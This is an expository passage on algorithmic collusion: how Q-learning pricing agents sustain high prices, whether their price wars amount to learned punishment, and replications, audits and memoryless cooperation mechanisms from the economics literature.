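Two Q-learners play the pricing game with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Each has the table of 225 states and 3,375 entries described earlier and chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each entry starts at the value the agent would get if its rival always chose prices at random.

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 speeds (β) at which exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. The speed determines how often the agents try each entry in their Q-tables. An agent reaches a particular entry by pure chance only if both sellers explore in one period, which produces the state, and the agent explores again in the next. Each entry gets about four such visits when exploration fades fastest, which is barely enough for decent learning, and about 450 when it fades slowest.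 Most of the detailed results come from a learning rate of 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, which give about 20 visits per entry.

A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods if that never happened. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, taking between 400,000 and several million periods. With β = 10⁻⁵, in the middle of its range, sessions took 850,000 periods on average. By then, an agent explores only about once in 5,000 periods. While one agent still explores often, the other's best reply keeps shifting, so play settles only when exploration has almost ended.

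The profit index ended up between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination of settings, so the high prices did not depend on a lucky choice of parameters. At the settings used for the detailed results it averaged 0.85. The agents reached this level in different ways:

- In 28% of sessions, both charged the same constant price.
- In 37%, the prices were constant but different.
- In 24%, the agents cycled between two pairs of prices.
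- In 12%, the cycle was longer.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether each agent was playing a best reply to its rival. They held the rival's final strategy fixed, solved a system of linear equations for the true value of every price in every state, and compared the best prices with the ones the agent chose. In 50.5% of sessions, both agents played a best reply in every state they visited, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. The share was 67% when prices were constant and 2.5% when they followed a cycle of three or more periods.

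When agents did not play a best reply, they usually came close. The average loss over all sessions, including those that ended in an equilibrium, was 0.2% of discounted profit. Often the ideal price lay between two of the 15 available prices and the agent chose the wrong one of the two. The profit index was almost the same in the equilibrium sessions (0.854) as in all sessions (0.849), so high prices did not come mainly from badly trained pairs. For a threat to be credible, agents must play a best reply in all 225 states, including those they no longer visit. They very rarely did, although their average loss over all states was still below 2%.

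### The forced price cut

To find out why neither agent undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents had settled, then forced one to lower its price for a single period. They chose the price that would earn it the most in that period, while the other agent followed its learned strategy. From the next period on, both agents followed their learned strategies.

When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival on average cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions where both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The agent that had been forced to cut moved to a price just above the rival's new price.

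Under the demand function, each seller earns about 0.322 per period at a price of 1.78. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.354 in that period, a gain of 0.032. In the next period, with prices of about 1.56 and 1.54, it earns only 0.248, so it has already lost more than twice what it gained, and prices are still below their old level. Calvano and colleagues found that, over the whole episode, the cut reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

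They read this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, and therefore as genuine collusion. One of their arguments is that after a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move away from it first. They also found that harsher responses went with higher profits across learning settings, with a correlation of 0.76.

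The response is milder than the permanent punishment of a trigger strategy. Trigger strategies never appeared in the experiment because the agents explore. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, each agent still chooses at random 13.5% of the time after 500,000 periods, and at least one of them does in about a quarter of periods. A trigger strategy would turn almost any of these random choices into a lasting price war, so pairs that can resume high prices after a disturbance do better. In 92% of sessions, the agents returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible starting points.

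Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. They trained each pair for a fixed two million periods and restarted it from a random state every 10,000 periods. The price index averaged 0.668, with a standard deviation of 0.184. That average corresponds to a price of 1.775. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 have a profit index of about 0.86, close to the profit index of 0.85 from 2020.

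The forced price cut had the same effect. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.303 on average, and in 98.2% of pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern. This sequence is therefore well established, at least for pairs that trained together, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the view that it is punishment.

### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market one feature at a time, keeping the learning settings fixed.

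| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Original version | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

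In theory, high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, and the agents also have more to learn. The table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three agents explore for longer and learn more slowly, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75, so part of the drop reflects insufficient training. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later experiments found levels comparable to the algorithms'.

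Unequal costs lower the index for a different reason. Maximising joint profit would require the low-cost seller to sell more and the high-cost seller to sell less, but the high-cost seller has no way to receive compensation for its lost sales. The agents still coordinated, but on prices that favoured the high-cost seller and gave up some of the available joint profit. When the costs were 1 and 0.25, the high-cost seller's profit, relative to its competitive level, was 44% higher than the low-cost seller's.

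In the version with random demand, the term for buying nothing in the demand function, which is otherwise 1, takes one of three values each period, and the agents set prices before they know which. The values are 0.55, 1 and 1.82 for the smaller shocks and 0.37, 1 and 2.72 for the larger ones. One period's shock does not help predict the next, so the agents cannot learn to anticipate shocks.

Entry and exit were the most disruptive. A third seller (or a second, in a market that otherwise had one) stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods, then left for about as long. Fewer than 10% of sessions ended in an equilibrium, and rivals often responded to a price cut too weakly to make it unprofitable.

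Varying the discount factor tests the deterrence explanation, because a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war. As the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index dropped smoothly from above 0.80 to 0.16. Little of that 0.16 needs explaining, because two sellers who charge the lowest available price above 1.473 already have an index of 0.12. Agents without memory also stayed close to this level.

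Below a discount factor of 0.35, however, the index rose slightly again, which deterrence cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the learning rule. Once an entry in the Q-table has settled, the latest profit makes up a share α(1 − δ) of it. With α = 0.15, this share is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.15 at a discount factor of zero. An agent with a discount factor of zero therefore reacts twenty times as strongly to each new profit, and its estimates are noisier. Changing the discount factor affects how well the agent learns as well as how much it cares about the future, so the test does not isolate the effect of patience.

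### Sellers who move in turn

Two pricing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) therefore let two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so that each price stays in place for two periods. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply. The seller with the lower price, p, serves the whole market and sells 1 − p units. Sellers with equal prices split these sales. The seven possible prices are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. Joint profit is highest at a price of 1/2, where each seller earns 0.125 per period.

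When an agent moves, it sees only its rival's current price, so its table has 49 entries. After each move, it adds up its profit from that period, its discounted profit from the next period (when the rival responds), and the discounted value of its own next move. The exploration rate starts at 100% and falls to 0.1% by the halfway point of a 500,000-period run.

Theory does not predict prices at cost here, even among competitive sellers. Maskin and Tirole showed in 1988 that patient sellers who take turns setting prices may hold a fixed price or go through a cycle, undercutting each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Klein uses the most competitive of these cycles as the competitive benchmark, in which each seller earns about 0.061 per period.

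Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, 241 of them at the monopoly price. In those 241 runs, Klein also forced one seller to cut its price. Prices then spiralled downward, and the deviating seller lost more than it had gained from the cut. In each run, prices later jumped back to 1/2 in a single step, but the jumps came at different times, so the average over all runs looks like a gradual recovery.

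Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the experiment and sorted the 1,000 runs by where they ended.

| Final prices | Share of runs | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Repeated undercutting and recovery | 29.5% | 0.094 |
| Both 1/2 (monopoly price) | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |

The most common outcome was a stable price well below the monopoly price. In 3.3% of runs, the agents got stuck above the monopoly price, where both would earn more if they lowered their prices together. Early random choices determine which outcome a pair reaches, much as they do in the stag hunt.

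Siegieda also gave the two agents different amounts of memory and concluded that this stabilises collusion, but the evidence is mixed. When one agent remembered two prices and the other remembered one, the share of runs at the monopoly price doubled to 51.2%. When one agent had no memory, the cycles disappeared, but 74.2% of runs ended at a price of 1/6, where profits are barely above the benchmark. Siegieda says prices were higher in this case than with equal memory, but the reported outcomes imply an average price of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for equal memory.

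The number of available prices matters more in Klein's game than in the original one. With 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Most went through cycles in which the same agent always made the costly jump back to a high price and the other benefited. This is probably partly because the finer grid allows smaller undercuts, which are more profitable. The smallest possible cut from 1/2 earns 0.222 with seven prices and 0.248 with 25, compared with 0.125 for matching the rival. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but customers would see constantly changing prices and might take them for a sign of competition.

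### When a low price is hard to interpret

In these experiments, agents always know what their rival charged, and there is no innocent explanation for a price cut. Real sellers also cut prices when their costs fall or demand weakens. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in a single firm's cost or demand. They acknowledge that such changes could make high prices harder to sustain, because the rival cannot tell whether a low price is a departure from the usual pattern or a response to new conditions.

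In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learners in a model by the economists Green and Porter. Sellers in the model cannot observe what their rivals do, and a low market price may be due to a rival or to weak demand. The Q-learners still learned to collude. Low prices triggered price wars that were harsh at first and then faded, whether the cause was a demand shock or an actual deviation. Green and Porter's theory also has price wars without any cheating, because if sellers excused every low price that weak demand might explain, cheaters would go unpunished. The 2021 journal version adds the condition that the agents have enough time to complete their learning.

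### Is learning too slow for real markets?

Learning time may be the main practical obstacle. If sellers revise their prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods take about eight years. If they revise them once a day, it takes more than 2,300 years. Klein adds that the agents may have to learn anew whenever a competitor arrives or costs and demand shift, and few markets would go that long without such changes. The poor results with random entry and exit suggest that this is a serious problem.

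Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle. They compared the agents with hypothetical ones that explore equally often but otherwise always charge the competitive price. The comparison agents must explore too because random prices between 1.43 and 1.97 are above the competitive price on average. The learning agents earned more from early on, though only slightly more at first. Customers could therefore pay higher prices long before learning ends, but the firms would still have to tolerate a great many random prices in the meantime.

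Periods can also be much shorter than five minutes. At one decision per second, 850,000 periods take less than ten days, and trading in financial markets can be even faster. Calvano and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that their model does not describe such markets, where individual firms usually have less power over prices.

Firms could also train their agents in a simulation, where a session takes only seconds. A chess or Go program that has practised against itself can use nearly everything it has learned against a new opponent, but pricing agents have learned to coordinate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The index then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, without further exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out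 that this recovery still takes tens of thousands of periods of live pricing. At five minutes per period, 30,000 periods take about 104 days. Simulation could therefore shorten an impossibly long delay to a matter of months, provided that the simulated market resembles the real one and the rival's agent has had similar training.

The remaining option is to use an algorithm that learns faster. Tabular Q-learning treats prices of 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one from trying the other. A method that estimates a smooth function, for example with a neural network, updates its estimates for similar prices together. Calvano and colleagues expected this to speed up learning but used the tabular method, because a neural network requires many design choices that have no economic interpretation and make the results harder to explain.

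Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, tested two common deep learning methods in a market modelled on air travel. Each airline has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure and sees the latest prices and how many seats are left, which makes a Q-table impractical. Both methods learned to charge high prices and to respond to price cuts, even though the deadline should rule out enforced collusion. On the last day, both sellers should compete because there is no time left to punish a price cut. Since they will compete on the last day regardless, a price cut the day before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The methods converged to competitive play only when Friedrich and colleagues deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

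These results show that high prices are not limited to agents with small Q-tables or to markets that never end. They are weaker evidence about how quickly agents learn to charge those prices, because the agents trained over many episodes, each covering all the ticket sales for one flight. To train agents this way, an airline would need either a very large number of departures or a good simulator.

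## Do the agents punish price cuts?

When one agent is forced to cut its price, the other lowers its own, and both prices soon return to their old level. If the threat of this price war keeps the agents from undercutting each other, they run a cartel in the economist's sense, and neither would gain by leaving it. If not, prices are high only because neither agent has found a profitable cut, and a better algorithm or a manager who experiments with prices could find one and bring prices down.

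A punishment scheme must respond to departures from a path of prices and make all of them unprofitable, including those planned over many periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that a trigger strategy may treat any unexpected price as a breach, not just a price cut. To find out whether the agents' strategies punish departures this way, researchers have to disturb the agents and observe how they respond.

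### The case for learned punishment

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, high prices should disappear when the agents cannot remember a price cut or give no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2023 to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. In their model, two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to supply, and buyers pay up to 2. The sellers choose from 15 prices, and the competitive price is the lowest one above cost, about 1.07. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared random exploration that fades over time with exploration through optimistic initialisation.

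With random exploration, agents without memory almost always ended at a price of 1.07 and never more than one step above it. With optimistic initialisation, they kept prices well above cost, although without memory they could not punish price cuts. Agents that remembered the last pair of prices but had a discount factor close to zero also competed under random exploration and charged high prices under optimistic initialisation. At higher discount factors, the randomly exploring agents with memory charged more, and the most patient ones earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. These patient agents also responded to forced price cuts with price wars, while the optimistically initialised agents that had no memory or no patience did not.

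Calvano and colleagues conclude that random exploration leads patient agents with memory to genuine collusion. The results show that the high prices in this setting depend on memory and patience, as deterrence predicts, but they do not show how the agents use their memory. An agent that remembers the last two prices has 225 situations to learn about instead of one, so it can punish, but it can also go wrong in more ways. As noted earlier, changing the discount factor also changes how well a Q-learner learns.

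In simpler markets, researchers can read the strategies directly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners in such a market learn to punish deviations, and that the most successful ones learn "win-stay, lose-shift". In the game with two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, a seller following this strategy charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they did not. After a single undercut, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one. The seller that undercuts earns 0.030 more in that period but 0.115 less in the next, so a patient seller has no reason to try it.

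### Price rises also start price wars

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price increase, like a price cut, sets off an aggressive price war. Agents could even settle on outcomes worse than the one-period Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the response to price increases by forcing one agent in each of their 1,024 pairs to charge the monopoly price of 1.925 for a single period. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price from a usual level of 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then returned as they do after an undercut. Under the demand function, a seller that alone raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 reduces its own profit from 0.32 to 0.26 and increases its rival's from 0.32 to 0.40. The rival has no reason to deter such an increase, because the rival benefits from it and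 the other seller already loses by it. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes such an increase as an invitation to collude, and a human seller would be unlikely to respond with a price war.

The test shows that the agents respond to a change in price whether or not it threatens them. An observer who sees only the response to a cut could easily mistake it for a targeted threat. The response may still deter price cuts, however. Calvano and colleagues reply that even a trigger strategy punishes higher prices, so the collusion is still genuine, though they find it puzzling that agents learn to do this by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin also accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium.

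### A price war without an equilibrium

Two sellers' strategies can produce a price war that makes a price cut unprofitable and still not be an equilibrium. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example with two prices, C (1.925) and D (1.473). Each strategy has four letters, which give the seller's next price after CC, CD, DC and DD. In each pair, the first letter is the seller's own last price and the second is its rival's. Seller 1 follows CCDC and seller 2 follows CDCC.

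Both start at C. Then someone forces seller 1 to charge D for one period.

- Seller 1 now remembers DC and charges D again.
- Seller 2 remembers CD and also charges D.
- Both now remember DD, so both return to C.

The cut earns seller 1 an extra 0.0304 and then costs it 0.1146, so it is unprofitable if the discount factor is above 0.265. This looks just like successful punishment, even though seller 1 charges C after CD and so never reacts when seller 2 undercuts. Seller 2 could earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.337 by charging D forever. Forcing seller 2 to cut its price as well would have exposed the problem in this example, but with 15 prices, a test would have to cover far more possible deviations.

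With two prices, den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of strategies. Only three pairs can be equilibria: both sellers always charge D, both use a permanent trigger strategy, or both use win-stay, lose-shift. The last two involve punishment, but they are equilibria only when the agents explore little enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, the exploration rate must be below 51.5% for the trigger strategy and below 29.2% for win-stay, lose-shift.

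They then ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. Win-stay, lose-shift began to spread only after exploration dropped below its threshold, which suggests that the agents were responding to real incentives. In the end, 41% of pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% played the trigger strategy and 3.6% always charged the low price. The other 53% were not in equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so high prices were far more common than equilibria with punishment.

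This count requires each seller's strategy to be a best reply in all four states, even those the pair no longer visits. For example, if one seller follows win-stay, lose-shift and the other follows CDCC, neither can gain by leaving the high price, but the pair does not count as an equilibrium. The 53% therefore probably includes some pairs in which neither seller could gain by undercutting the high price.

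Den Boer and colleagues also objected that the 2020 experiment reported only the average response to a price cut, which could hide many pairs that responded differently. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the rival lowered its price in almost every pair, which largely answers the objection.

The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. According to the 2022 paper, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of total discounted profit, but the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. This is an argument against adopting the algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether agents that have finished learning punish price cuts.

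### Matching agents with strangers

Firms that train their agents separately need strategies that work with unfamiliar rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained Q-learners in a version of the pricing game with 20 prices, then paired agents from different training sessions without letting them learn further. Collusion broke down, and prices moved to the one-period Nash equilibrium. More rounds of play did not restore collusion. Prices recovered once the agents resumed learning, much as in the 2020 experiment. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted too closely to the rival it trained with.

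Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same kind of test on their 1,024 pairs, with learning and exploration switched off. The average price index was 0.669 when agents played their training partners and 0.134 in 2,000 random matches with strangers. Prices ended up below the competitive level in 7.4% of the random matches. Being used to different high prices does not seem to explain the drop, because strangers from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138.

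These results show that successful coordination depends on which sellers are paired. They are weaker evidence against punishment, because sellers that do punish price cuts could also fail the test. Suppose a seller with a trigger strategy expects a price of 1.78 and its rival, which uses the same kind of strategy, expects 1.70. Each treats the other's usual price as a breach, and both switch to the competitive price. Even sellers that expect the same price must start at that price to sustain it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 possible starting states, and in most of those a strict trigger strategy would begin by punishing.

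Eschenbaum and colleagues kept prices high after a change of partner, at least in some versions of the market, by letting each agent see only its own last price. Such an agent learns simpler patterns, and a new partner's unfamiliar prices cannot confuse it. It also cannot punish a rival's price cut, because it never sees one. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, also found high prices among agents that ignored their rivals' actions, and attributed them to "self-punishment". This is not enforced collusion, because the rival does not respond to the price cut. An authority that looked only for programs that track competitors' prices would miss such agents, even though customers pay more.

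### Returning from anywhere

In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for a simpler explanation of the recovery after a price war than that the agents forgive each other and resume their agreement, as they seem to do. With frozen policies, last period's two prices completely determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs, so the sellers must eventually return to one, and from then on they repeat the same cycle or stay at the same prices.

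The researchers followed every pair of agents from all 225 starting states. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all the starting states led to a single resting pattern. These pairs therefore return to that pattern after any disturbance, whether a price cut, a price increase or a random error.

For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers and disturbed them in the same way. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs, so the return alone is poor evidence of a learned agreement. Training did shorten the return from about 14 periods to 5, and it more often brought the sellers back to high prices.

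But a single resting pattern is not evidence against punishment either. Two sellers who follow win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price game return to the high price from all four states, and their strategies form an equilibrium in which price cuts are unprofitable. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what a seller could earn by deviating.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the agents with scripted opponents, one of which played a trigger strategy that started at a high price. Of 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and permanently lost the high prices. Evidently, the agents had not learned a general rule against undercutting. But they had never faced this opponent before and could not learn from it, so the result is weak evidence about whether their training partners had deterred them.

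The audit also compared the agents' responses to a rival's last price with the most profitable one-period responses. The two were only weakly correlated (0.18 on average). This is weak evidence on its own, because a seller that punishes also gives up current profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then wrote two punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables the same size as the agents'. One rule punished for as long as the rival undercut, and the other punished forever. Both worked as intended, so the agents' memory was large enough for a clear punishment strategy.

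### The most profitable deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the usual profit calculation for a one-period price cut. The cut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92%. On average the seller gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, with later profits discounted at 0.95. In the other 78 pairs, the rival responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

This calculation assumes that the seller cuts its price once and then returns to its learned strategy. A profit-maximizing seller would also plan its later prices. Because the rival's policy is frozen, we can compute the best plan exactly with dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every state by calculating each state's value.

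Let s be the current state, and let r(s) be the price that the rival's table prescribes there. If the seller charges a, it earns π(a, r(s)) now, and the next state is the pair of prices (a, r(s)). The value V of a state under the best plan therefore satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ π(a, r(s)) + δ × V(a, r(s)) ].

Each of the 225 states has one such equation. One way to solve them is to start with any 225 values, insert them on the right-hand side to get new values, and repeat until the values stop changing. With δ = 0.95, each round reduces the largest error by at least 5%. The gain from the best deviation is V at the sellers' usual prices minus the value of continuing with the learned strategy.

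In the example by den Boer and colleagues, seller 2's profits are worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75 if it keeps to the high price. If it undercuts in every period, seller 1 never responds, and seller 2's profits are worth 0.3679/0.05 = 7.36, a gain of 9%.

In the audit, the best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

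A seller can profit from a long-term plan that starts with a price cut even if a single cut is unprofitable. Suppose two sellers earn 0.32 each at a price of 1.78, and a cut by one of them starts a three-period price war in which that seller earns 0.22 per period. The war costs it roughly 0.3 in total. If the seller finds that its rival then returns to 1.78 while it stays at 1.66 itself, it earns 0.35 in every later period, and the extra profit is worth roughly 0.5 today. If it returned to 1.78 as well, it would have no lasting gain to offset the cost of the war.

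Such opportunities can remain because the agents stop looking for them. As exploration fades, a pair visits fewer states, and the entries for the others stop changing, often after very little experience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because neither agent tries the deviations that would pay. They suggest that the outcome may be a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's beliefs are correct about what it experiences but untested about everything else.

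Their figures seem to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which both agents played a best reply along their usual path in about half of the sessions and lost only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to what each study calculated. As they read it, the 2020 procedure measures what an agent gains by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy, and it checks only the states the pair normally visits. An agent can pass that test and still gain from a longer series of price changes that leads through other states. The description of the 2020 method supports this reading, because the method solves a system of linear equations, and finding the best later price in every state would require nonlinear ones.

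Training also affected the results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts until their strategies were stable, as in the 2020 experiment. The one-period cut lost money in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the typical gain after complete training.

A real competitor should also not expect to earn this gain. To compute the plan, it would have to know the rival's response to every pair of prices, and the rival would have to stop learning. A competitor without this knowledge would need to experiment, and would lose profit in each price war along the way.

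### Why another audit finds punishment

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested Q-learners in the same pricing game and classified them as punishing. Their audit is mainly about language models, and they included the Q-learners to check that they could detect punishment in agents already known to punish. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with its price in the original market.

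Even a seller that only wants to maximise current profit lowers its price somewhat when a rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the rival's cut. If one firm cut its price from 1.81 to 1.63, such a seller would cut its own by 0.05 to 0.08. The Q-learners responded by 1.30 per unit, which would be a cut of 0.23 here, and the initial cut lost money. So their reaction is much stronger than ordinary competition can explain.

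Tran and Yu count any such response as enforcement, regardless of the rule that produces it, as long as the deviation they test is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso test whether any deviation is profitable. Both find that the rival responds strongly and that a short price cut is usually unprofitable. Tran and Yu's test cannot detect a profitable deviation that lasts many periods, because the deviating seller returns to its learned strategy after one period. Calculating the best deviation can reveal one, but even if that deviation is profitable, the price war may still deter others.

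The agents may deter one-period price cuts better than longer deviations because of how they explore. During training, an agent that tries a random price usually returns to the price it considers best in the next period. Each agent therefore has some experience of what follows a short cut, and its estimates can reflect the price war. Late in training, it would almost never choose a series of unusual prices by chance. The price war may thus help protect high prices against the deviations the agents are likely to try, but leave them vulnerable to a competitor that can plan further ahead.

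## High prices from estimation errors and incomplete exploration

In Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), agents without memory restricted output even though they could not deter one another from producing more. Their restraint must therefore have come from how they estimated profits.

Agents without memory have only one Nash equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect every time. Q-learners may fail to reach it because they don't try every action often enough or because they never settle down. If they do settle down, each faces a rival whose behaviour is fixed, and with enough exploration each finds the best reply, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

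### Cooperation without memory

Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, here 1.8, and they split it equally. Putting the money in counts as cooperating.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Alice defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting always pays 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

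*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) studies an extreme case of such a game. The agents have a learning rate of 1, so their estimate for each action is the last payoff they received from it. They use Boltzmann exploration and almost never choose the action with the lower estimate. The wider the gap between the two estimates, the less often they choose it.

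Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate, with estimates of 3.6 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If one of them tries defecting, cooperation collapses within a few periods, and both end up with estimates of 2 for defecting and 1.8 for cooperating. If one of them now tries cooperating alone, it earns 1.8 and nothing changes. But if both try it in the same period, each earns 3.6 and cooperation returns.

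Ending cooperation therefore takes one trial across a gap of 1.6, and restoring it takes two simultaneous trials across gaps of 0.2. At a Boltzmann temperature of 0.1, the first happens about once in 4.4 million periods and the second about once in 70. The agents cooperate almost all the time, although neither can punish the other. Waltman and Kaymak prove that, as exploration vanishes, the agents converge to cooperation if

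w − v > 2(v − u),

where w is the payoff from joint cooperation, v the payoff from joint defection and u the payoff from cooperating alone. If the inequality points the other way, they converge to defection.

The result depends on how the agents explore and on the payoffs. Under ε-greedy exploration, the size of the gap doesn't matter, so one trial is always more likely than two at once, and the same reasoning leads to defection. In the pricing game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, w − v is 0.114 and 2(v − u) is 0.210, so these agents would compete. Waltman and Kaymak report that their results held up fairly well in experiments with lower learning rates and more exploration.

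### Spontaneous coupling

With a lower learning rate, estimates carry over from one phase of play to the next, and cooperation can also survive ε-greedy exploration. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls this mechanism spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimation errors become correlated because each agent's payoff depends on both agents' actions.

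In a short example of one cycle, both agents have a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of zero. They have cooperated for a while, and occasional trials have raised their estimates for defecting almost as high as those for cooperating.

| Period | What happens | Alice: cooperate / defect | Bob: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.50 / 3.44 | 3.50 / 3.44 |
| 1 | Alice tries defecting, Bob cooperates | 3.50 / 3.51 | 3.16 / 3.44 |
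| 2 | Both defect | 3.50 / 3.21 | 3.16 / 3.15 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 3.52 / 3.21 | 3.25 / 3.15 |

In period 1, Alice earns 3.8 and comes to prefer defecting. Bob earns only 1.8, so his estimate for cooperating drops and he prefers defecting too. In period 2 they earn 2 each, which lowers both estimates for defecting. Their estimates for cooperating don't change because neither agent cooperated, so both return to cooperation. If both estimates for defecting had started at 3.46, Bob would have kept defecting for two more periods.

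Alice's comparison is mistaken because her figure for cooperating comes mostly from periods when Bob cooperated, while her figure for defecting now includes a period when Bob defected. If she had compared the two actions against the same behaviour by Bob, defecting would have been better by 0.2 every time.

Banchio and Mantegazza ran simulations with a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and 10% exploration. The agents learned to defect when g was low, but at higher values they mostly cooperated, with irregular bouts of joint defection. The agents have no memory of what the other did, so these bouts are not price wars that punish cheating, though they might look that way to an observer.

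### Why learning speeds matter

To analyse the cycle mathematically, Banchio and Mantegazza make the updates ever smaller and more frequent. Chance then averages out, and each estimate follows a smooth path at the speed of its expected update. For g = 1.8, a discount factor of zero and ε = 0.1, the equations while both agents prefer cooperating are

dQ_C/dt = α × 0.95 × (3.51 − Q_C)

dQ_D/dt = α × 0.05 × (3.71 − Q_D).

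The factors 0.95 and 0.05 are the probabilities of choosing each action. Against a partner who cooperates 95% of the time, the average payoff is 3.51 for cooperating and 3.71 for defecting. When both prefer defecting, the two probabilities swap and the average payoffs fall to 1.89 and 2.09.

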